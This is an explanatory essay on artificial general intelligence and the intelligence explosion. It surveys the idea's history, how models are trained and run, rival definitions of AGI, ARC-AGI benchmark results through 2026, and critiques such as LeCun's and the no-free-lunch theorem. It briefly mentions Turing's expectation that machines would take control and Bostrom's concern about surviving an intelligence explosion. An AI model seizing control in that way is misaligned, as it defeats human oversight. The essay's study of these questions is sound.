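# Artificial general intelligence, the intelligence explosion and how they change our view of the world

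## Where the idea came from and how AI systems are built

In an intelligence explosion, artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over much of AI research and build better successors, compressing years of progress into months or less. Writers on the subject usually start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system whose abilities are roughly as broad as a human's, though definitions differ. Many expect the process to lead to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain of interest.

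The most concrete form of the question is what happens when AI systems can do the work of the researchers who build them. In most of that work, a researcher thinks a change in how a system learns might improve it, writes the code, waits for the chips to run a trial, reads the result and decides what to try next. If software can do all of this, each better system is also a better researcher, and a company can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. People have disagreed since the 1960s about whether progress would then speed up, and for how long.

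### From Turing's lecture to company plans

Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, presented an early version of the idea to the public on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. The British mathematician, one of the founders of computer science, thought that once machines began to think, they would "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The blogger lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, gives a timeline of forerunners that includes the novelist Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. It also includes lectures from 1949 in which the mathematician John von Neumann described a critical level of complexity for machines that build machines. Machines below that level can produce only simpler ones, while each machine above it can produce something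 more complex than itself, a process that von Neumann noted could become "explosive".

The mechanism in its modern form came from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German naval ciphers during the war. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, and used the term "intelligence explosion" for what would follow once such machines designed better ones. He had sketched the same idea in 1959, already using the word "explosion". He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of the leading systems of 2026. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did.

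The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a much wider readership in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He took the word "singularity" from von Neumann, who had apparently meant the acceleration of technology in general. Vinge applied it to the creation of intelligence greater than human, beyond which he thought prediction would fail. Besides AI, he described three other routes to such intelligence. Computer networks might "wake up", people might join themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

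In *The Singularity Is Near*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) based his case mainly on a long historical trend. He proposed a "law of accelerating returns", under which technology, like biological evolution, advances exponentially. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. On that basis he forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. In his account, unlike Good's, the acceleration began long before any machine could do research, and self-improving AI is one more stage of it.

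In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) returned to the idea of a machine that improves itself, and called the process "recursive self-improvement". He was writing for the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He described a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and rewrite itself, and considered a very fast rise in its intelligence the most likely outcome. For safety planning, he advised designers to assume that this rise would take weeks or hours. "Recursive self-improvement" now has a broader meaning, covering any process in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps more in turn, whether or not progress accelerates.

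Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to academic philosophy and the general public at about the same time. Bostrom, then at Oxford, treated the speed of improvement as the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, divided by the difficulty of doing so. He also named a "crossover", which the online reading guide *Superintelligence 6* explains as the point where much of that effort comes from the AI itself. His practical concern was whether people could set the starting conditions so that they would survive an intelligence explosion.

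Few researchers in the field were persuaded by the intelligence explosion argument at first. A 2017 survey asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. Of those who answered, 29 per cent chose "likely" or "quite likely", 50 per cent chose "unlikely" or "quite unlikely", and the rest put the odds at about even.

Eight years later, companies were writing the first step of the argument into their plans. In October 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set itself deadlines of September 2026 for an automated "research intern" and March 2028 for a full automated AI researcher. In September 2026 it announced that it had met the first. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the singularity had arrived, and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival developer Anthropic, told the International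 Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity only in its "foothills". The three men were not using a common definition, so their remarks are better evidence that the idea has become respectable than that the singularity has begun.

### How developers build an AI system

Yudkowsky's seed AI was meant to improve itself by editing its own design. The systems that companies now hope to use as researchers work differently, which affects every later argument about how fast AI could improve.

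The core of such a system is a *model*, a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The function is an artificial neural network, and its behaviour depends on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Programmers do not choose the values of these parameters, and researchers can only partly explain why a given set of values produces a given answer. A model could not make itself cleverer simply by tidying its own code, because there is little code to tidy. Developers mostly get a better model by training one.

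*Training* is the process that sets the parameters. In its first and longest stage, pretraining, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and checks how well it predicts each next token. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives an error of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69. The program works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to more text. To predict text well, a model has to pick up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning.

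A freshly pretrained model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers change that in *post-training*. They train the model further on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Many tasks in mathematics and programming can be checked automatically, which is one reason models have improved so much at both.

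Running a finished model is called *inference*. The parameters stay fixed, and the model produces its output one token at a time. Many current models reason at length in writing before they answer. On hard problems, more reasoning tends to give better answers but costs more, so a system's ability depends partly on how much its user is willing to spend on each question.

An *agent* is a model together with software that lets it act. The model writes a command, for instance to search a folder or start an experiment. The software runs the command and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next command. This loop can go on for hours, and several agents can divide a job among themselves. Since AI research happens largely on computers, an agent can in principle attempt most of it.

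Training AI systems, running them and carrying out experiments all use *compute*, or computing power. Researchers often measure it by counting basic arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text, and running it takes about two. DeepMind's Chinchilla model, described in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 6 × 10²³ operations. A thousand chips that each sustained 400 trillion operations a second would finish in 17 days.

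The same chips could then run thousands of copies of the model. Each token of output takes about 140 billion operations. Inference uses chips less efficiently than training does, but if each chip managed only 100 trillion useful operations a second, the thousand chips would produce about 700,000 tokens a second. That is enough for about 14,000 copies, each writing 50 tokens a second, leaving out the extra computation needed for long documents. If the model could do research, its developer would gain a large research staff as soon as training ended, though the copies would have to share the chips with experiments and the next training run.

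### More chips and better methods

Researchers compare models using *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark shows progress only on the tasks it contains. Scores stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, and they are misleading if the questions have leaked into the training text. Benchmarks also favour work with answers that are easy to check, while the results of much research are hard to check.

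A developer can raise a model's score by using more compute or by using it better. Using it better means increasing *algorithmic efficiency*, written as A in this subject's equations. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 chips for 100 days, or 100,000 chip-days, and the model scores 40 per cent on a benchmark. Suppose also that each doubling of compute adds ten percentage points in this range. The developer can raise the score to 50 per cent by buying another 1,000 chips and training on all 2,000 for 100 days. It can also reach 50 per cent with the original 1,000 chips if its researchers find a method that needs half the compute for the same result. If it does both, it gets the equivalent of 400,000 chip-days with the old method.

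| | 1,000 chips | 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Old method (A = 1) | 40% | 50% |
| Better method (A = 2) | 50% | 60% |

The quantity that matters is A multiplied by the amount of compute, which researchers often call effective compute. The figures here are invented, and real gains are less tidy. A method that halves the compute needed for one ability may do little for another, or may work only in large models. Adding chips requires money, factories and electricity, while finding a better method requires ideas and experiments. Once a company has a better method, every chip it owns becomes more productive at no further cost. AI systems that did research could raise A without new factories, although their experiments would still need chips.

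The strongest publicly available models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, and the leading developers have stronger unreleased models. When such models work as agents, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they do less well on work that is less clearly defined.

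## What artificial general intelligence has been taken to mean

Whether any of these models counts as AGI depends on what the term means, and people have used it quite differently. Mark Gubrud introduced it in a 1997 article about military technology. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can take over almost any industrial or military task that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularized the term among computer scientists from 2001. They meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. More exact definitions fall into five families, and a system can count as AGI under one but not another.

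### Performance in every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed the most general definition. They wanted a measure that would apply to a person, a fly or a chatbot, so they avoided any list of human tasks. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), taken over every environment μ in the set E

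- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the same history.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
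- E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the coins are the observation and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess.

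The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. As a result, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence. It excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others, so a crude program that learns simple patterns in any environment would score higher. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a human would score.

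Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Finding K requires finding the shortest program that describes an environment, but some shorter candidates may run for ever without finishing, and no general method can identify them all. There are also infinitely many environments to test. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore looked for a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The weights also depend partly on the programming language. Legg and Hutter expected the difference between reasonable languages to be small, but a ten-bit difference in K would change an environment's weight about a thousandfold. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

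### Economically valuable work

OpenAI gave the best-known economic definition in its 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This relates AGI to jobs and wages, but OpenAI did not specify in the charter whether to measure "most" by occupations, hours or pay, which could give different answers. It is also unclear whether physical work counts, although Morris and colleagues took OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that it does not.

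Morris and colleagues also objected that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear market value. And if the test is the work that AI systems actually do, a capable system could fail it because the law or public opinion kept it out of a job. They preferred to ask what a system could do if people let it. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than its charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

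### Levels of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, replaced the single threshold with a grid. Its rows show depth, meaning how well a system performs compared with people, and its two columns show breadth. A narrow system handles a clearly defined set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

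| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
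| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

From level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and may do much better on a few. Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI", the level of the median skilled adult, came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI, but they placed OpenAI's threshold at "Virtuoso", the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults.

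The grid does not include a test. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass, though they expected that share to be very high but probably below 100 per cent. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the all-or-nothing split between narrow and general, and proposed five degrees of generality.

### A profile of human abilities

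*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability is measured with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people and is worth up to ten points, so a system must score 100 to count as an AGI.

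| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are from October 2025, and developers have since released better models, but the scores still show how uneven a model's abilities can be. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, such as a user's corrections or the events of an earlier session.

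Adding up the points can hide a gap of this kind. A system with full marks in nine abilities and nothing in the tenth would score 90, even if most jobs required the missing ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the total because strength in one area can make up for a complete lack of ability in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubted that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions could be generally intelligent. Both objections apply to scores below 100, since a system has to do well in every ability to reach 100. Hendrycks and colleagues note that their score measures human-level ability and does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

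### Efficiency at learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or practice. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns what it already knows, and what it then experiences, into new skills. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

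intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value of reaching it. C is a course of practice that gets the system to that level, Pr(C) is its probability, and the sum covers all such courses. GD, the generalisation difficulty, measures how far a good solution differs from anything the system could have copied from its practice or its starting knowledge. P is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and E is the relevant new information it received during practice.

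Suppose two systems learn the same task to the same standard, both with a generalization difficulty (GD) of 0.6 and priors (P) of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The second needs 0.5, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or 1. They end up equally skilled, but the first is twice as intelligent on this measure. Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of the shortest possible programs, so nobody can compute them exactly.

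He disagreed with Legg and Hutter about the range of tasks. He thought any measure of intelligence needs a stated scope, so it made no sense to aim for intelligence on an absolute scale. In his view, the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess is the range of tasks relevant to humans, whose own intelligence he considered highly specialised.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles require only basic ideas that Chollet considered innate in humans, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5 per cent. Soon afterwards a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that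 reasons at length before it answers, achieved a result that *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes as remarkable. That paper introduced harder puzzles of the same kind, which require longer chains of reasoning.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, came to suspect that models had trained on large numbers of similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on grids of plain numbers, the model's written reasoning included the colours that those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned the colours.

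*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's next test, which replaced the puzzles with short games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level at the first attempt. To score a level, it divides a typical good human player's number of moves by the AI's number of moves and squares the result, so an AI that needs ten times as many moves as the human gets 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight. In March 2026 the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent.

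Scores then rose very quickly, partly because of a dispute about memory. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move, as The Decoder reported. The score puzzled OpenAI because the model had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the tripling to keeping the reasoning between moves and summarising older material instead of cutting it off.

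In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's next flagship model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning. It also used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent with the adapter, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

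The adapted score is probably the better guide to what the system can do, since people do not forget their reasoning after every move. OpenAI's adapter preserves memory and does not supply strategies for particular games. The foundation did have good reason to distrust custom software in general. One program that researchers designed around a few of the games raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, but left it at zero on another.

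ARC-AGI-3 shows that models can now work out unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people, which they could not do in March. But even a perfect score does not measure intelligence as Chollet's formula defines it, because the test counts moves, while the formula also divides by prior knowledge, and models have an enormous amount of that from training. In 2019 Chollet advised against using such a test on systems with more relevant built-in knowledge than people have.

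### Superintelligence, consciousness and autonomy

AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence on most definitions. Morris and colleagues reserve the term "superintelligence" for general systems that outperform every human. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher standard. It defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The superintelligent system would also finish perhaps ten times faster. Legg and Hutter, who co-wrote the paper, now use their 2007 formula only as an informal guide to the idea that intelligence lies on a continuous scale.

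None of the five families requires consciousness, the capacity for subjective experience, so an AGI might or might not be conscious. Morris and colleagues left it out because they thought a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, and because scientists have no agreed way to measure consciousness.

Autonomy is harder to separate, because OpenAI's charter includes it in its definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, from no use of AI at all, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. On their account, people could build an AGI and still use it only to answer questions. This matters for self-improvement, since a company could have a system that can do research and still require a person to approve each experiment.

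### Five verdicts on one system

Whether GPT-6.2 Astra counts as artificial general intelligence can depend heavily on the definition. Its predecessor had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Yet the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet Epoch's standard for employees on any task from Epoch's own work.

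Legg and Hutter's formula can't be used to decide whether the model is an AGI, because nobody can calculate the score and they never set a threshold. The model would surely score far above Deep Blue. Its ability in mathematics would raise its score less than one might expect, because advanced problems take many bits to describe and so have tiny weights.

By OpenAI's definition, the answer is probably no. Very few people earn a living by proving theorems, while much valuable work is, like Epoch's tasks, loosely specified and hard to check. However, one organisation's tasks are only a small sample of the work done in the economy.

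The model is superhuman in parts of mathematics, but people can disagree about its general rating. That rating depends on whether the model matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and there is no agreed list of those tasks. Genewein and colleagues use the "Competent" level as their standard for AGI. Earlier in 2026, they judged that models were superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

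The mathematical results make no difference on the test of human abilities, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025. Epoch's tasks do not count directly towards the score either. The result would depend on whether the model had closed GPT-5's other gaps, above all in storing new memories.

Chollet's idea gives the most favourable answer, at least if ARC-AGI-3 is the test. When its reasoning is preserved, the model learns new games as efficiently as people do. But *ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and the games do not test research, which is one of those skills.

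### Whether AGI has already arrived

In February 2026 two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level general intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that humans have general intelligence and proposes judging machines by the kind of evidence that people accept for one another. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where three of the four work, describes three tiers of this evidence. The first consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues concluded that leading models had passed the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to demand the third,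 which very few humans reach.

They also accused sceptics of retreating after every AI success and predicting failure just beyond it. Events since February support this charge. *ARC-AGI-3* gave models' limited ability to handle new domains as a key reason for denying that they were AGI, and within months a model matched people on that test. The mathematical results of 2026 even provide some evidence for the third tier.

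In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had made an earlier version of the claim, arguing that language models were already AGIs because they could attempt such a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if a system is unreliable at the tasks it attempts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a related point about a simplified form of the claim. If the standard is a well-educated adult, a system has to match that adult across the whole range of abilities, and the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested did not. That evidence covers only GPT-5 and earlier models, so it cannot settle the matter for current ones. More recently, when OpenAI declared the AGI era on the strength of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC Prize's test, ARC Prize said that it was not claiming AGI, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's AGI number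 came from a harness, not the model*.

The weak point in the argument that AGI has arrived is its comparison with how people judge each other. A person who wins an olympiad medal and solves PhD-level problems in several fields can almost certainly learn an ordinary office job, so the medal is good evidence of other abilities. The same inference is less safe for a model that can settle a famous conjecture and then perform poorly on a routine research task. Chen and colleagues have a good case if AGI means broad competence at the level of many humans, but they have not shown that a system can do whatever a capable person could learn to do, which is what many people expect of AGI.

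An intelligence explosion depends on whether AI can do AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls AGI too vague a goalpost and recommends watching for a few specific abilities, including fully autonomous AI research and development. A system could match a well-educated adult in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities and be no better at AI research than most well-educated adults, while another system might do the research very well and still fail their tests of rhythm and musical judgment.

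## Whether general intelligence is a coherent thing to aim at

Some critics object to AGI however carefully it is defined. They argue that human intelligence is itself specialised, that a learner that is good at everything is mathematically impossible, that abilities do not fit on a single scale, or that AGI is a bad goal for research. These objections are largely independent, and some are much stronger than others.

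### Humans as specialists

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's sense of themselves as general is an illusion. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported.

LeCun and three co-authors soon gave the argument in full in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They consider two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, move around, handle objects and think abstractly. The other is that people can train for almost any occupation, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They find both reasons circular, because each uses what humans can do as the standard of generality,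 so humans are bound to meet it. They think evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and that people cannot become really good at many others.

Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest player in history, is only good compared with other humans. It is not especially hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. On the podcast, LeCun attributed the gap to the brain's limited memory and slow search through possible moves.

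Hassabis thought that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is Legg and Hutter's term for performance across every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis called a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, after Turing's idealised computer that can run any program. He accepted that every finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he was more impressed that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

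Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. This is certainly true. For example, ten yes-or-no facts can be combined in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible rules for turning them into one yes-or-no answer. Nobody could learn more than a tiny fraction of these rules. However, nearly all of them are arbitrary tables without any pattern, which no one has a reason to learn.

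Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't settle much either. With enough memory, an ordinary laptop could run any program, including one that did brilliant research, but it couldn't find that program by itself. His better evidence is that people have learned to fly aircraft and do calculus with roughly the same brains as ancestors who did neither. LeCun and his colleagues are right that "human-level" does not mean good at everything, but they have not shown that the breadth of human learning is an illusion.

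Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure this intelligence by how quickly the system learns new skills. They prefer this to existing definitions because they want a goal that is feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, and that of Hendrycks and colleagues as inconsistent because it treats human abilities as general. They also reject OpenAI's definition, because a tester would need an ever-growing list of jobs.

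The replacement has some of the same problems. Exceeding humans at any human task is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI set, even if the system can learn the tasks one at a time. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "utility" undefined, so people would still have to agree on which tasks matter. The most useful part of the proposal is its emphasis on learning, which it shares with Chollet's measure.

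Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones in practice, and write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. Training one model on conflicting tasks can make it worse at each, and AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on a single scientific problem. These are good reasons to build some specialised systems. But related tasks can also help one another, as Goldfeder and colleagues accept, and general-purpose language models have now settled open problems in mathematics.

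Their case against relying on such models includes a calculation by LeCun. If a model errs with probability e at each step, its chance of completing n steps correctly is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it would complete 1,000 steps correctly only 37 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Coding agents run tests and fix many of their own mistakes, which helps explain how they can finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

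### The no-free-lunch theorem

Critics of general intelligence often cite a mathematical result that Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved about search. An algorithm has a finite set of candidate solutions, each with a value that it can discover only by checking. It checks one candidate at a time and uses what it has found to choose the next. For any two such algorithms, a₁ and a₂,

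Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), taken over every possible problem f

- f is a problem, which assigns a value to every candidate.
- m is the number of different candidates the algorithm has checked.
- d is the list of values it has found, in order.
- P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a finds that list on problem f after m checks.

So every algorithm, including random search, finds good values equally often on average over all possible problems. An algorithm that does better than random search on some problems must do correspondingly worse on the rest.

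Suppose each of three boxes either holds a prize or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. One player opens the boxes from left to right. Another opens the left box and, if it is empty, skips to the right one. Both find a prize within two attempts in six of the eight arrangements, as would anyone who never opened the same box twice. Their equal success rate assumes that all eight arrangements count equally. If the person filling the boxes always puts a prize in the middle one, a player who starts there will always find one on the first attempt.

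Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (2003), give the exact conditions a set of problems must meet for a no-free-lunch theorem to hold. Every problem in the set must be equally likely, and the set must be closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. They report that practical problems are unlikely to meet the second condition. For example, someone looking for the highest point in a landscape can usually make progress by walking uphill. Shuffling the heights of all the points on the map would produce something unlike any real landscape, and walking uphill would be useless there.

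Chollet used the no-free-lunch theorem in a 2017 essay to argue that general intelligence does not exist and that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) with an example about coins. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to predict the next toss of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2). The table compares it with a predictor that assigns the same probability to every sequence of tosses, the kind of assumption the theorem makes.

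| Tosses so far | Chance of heads under Laplace's rule | Chance if all sequences are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 4 heads, no tails | 83% | 50% |
| 150 heads, 75 tails | 67% | 50% |
| 1,000 heads, no tails | 99.9% | 50% |

The second predictor never learns anything. Laplace's rule learns the bias of any coin, and loses very little if the coin is fair. A human is more general still, because a person can also notice that the tosses repeat in the order heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would treat that sequence as a coin that lands heads a third of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that some ways of learning are more general than others in the real world, where the past is a guide to the future. He pointed out that humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot, although evolution prepared neither for it.

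Some experiments support the idea that very different real problems have structure in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that random data can hardly ever be compressed, whereas real datasets compress easily. At most one random string in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. To see how far real datasets share this simplicity, they gave neural networks designed to recognise images tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged as if they were pictures. The networks still found patterns that held for new cases. Goldblum and colleagues also found that the language model GPT-3 favoured sequences with short descriptions, and that similar models did so even before any training.

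In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, David Wolpert (2020) writes that the theorems do not imply that all problems are equally likely in reality. He uses that assumption as a tool for comparing algorithms. He also warns that knowing the world is structured is not enough to work out which algorithm suits it. Researchers normally test several methods on held-back data and keep the one that does best. Without some assumption about the world, they could not justify keeping the method that did best rather than the one that did worst.

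Wolpert's warning means that we need evidence before calling any particular learner general. The experiments by Goldblum and colleagues provide such evidence, but only for the data they tested. The no free lunch theorem rules out a learner that beats every other on all conceivable problems. A system wouldn't need to do that to learn what humans can learn, so the theorem is a poor argument against AGI.

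### Putting abilities on one scale

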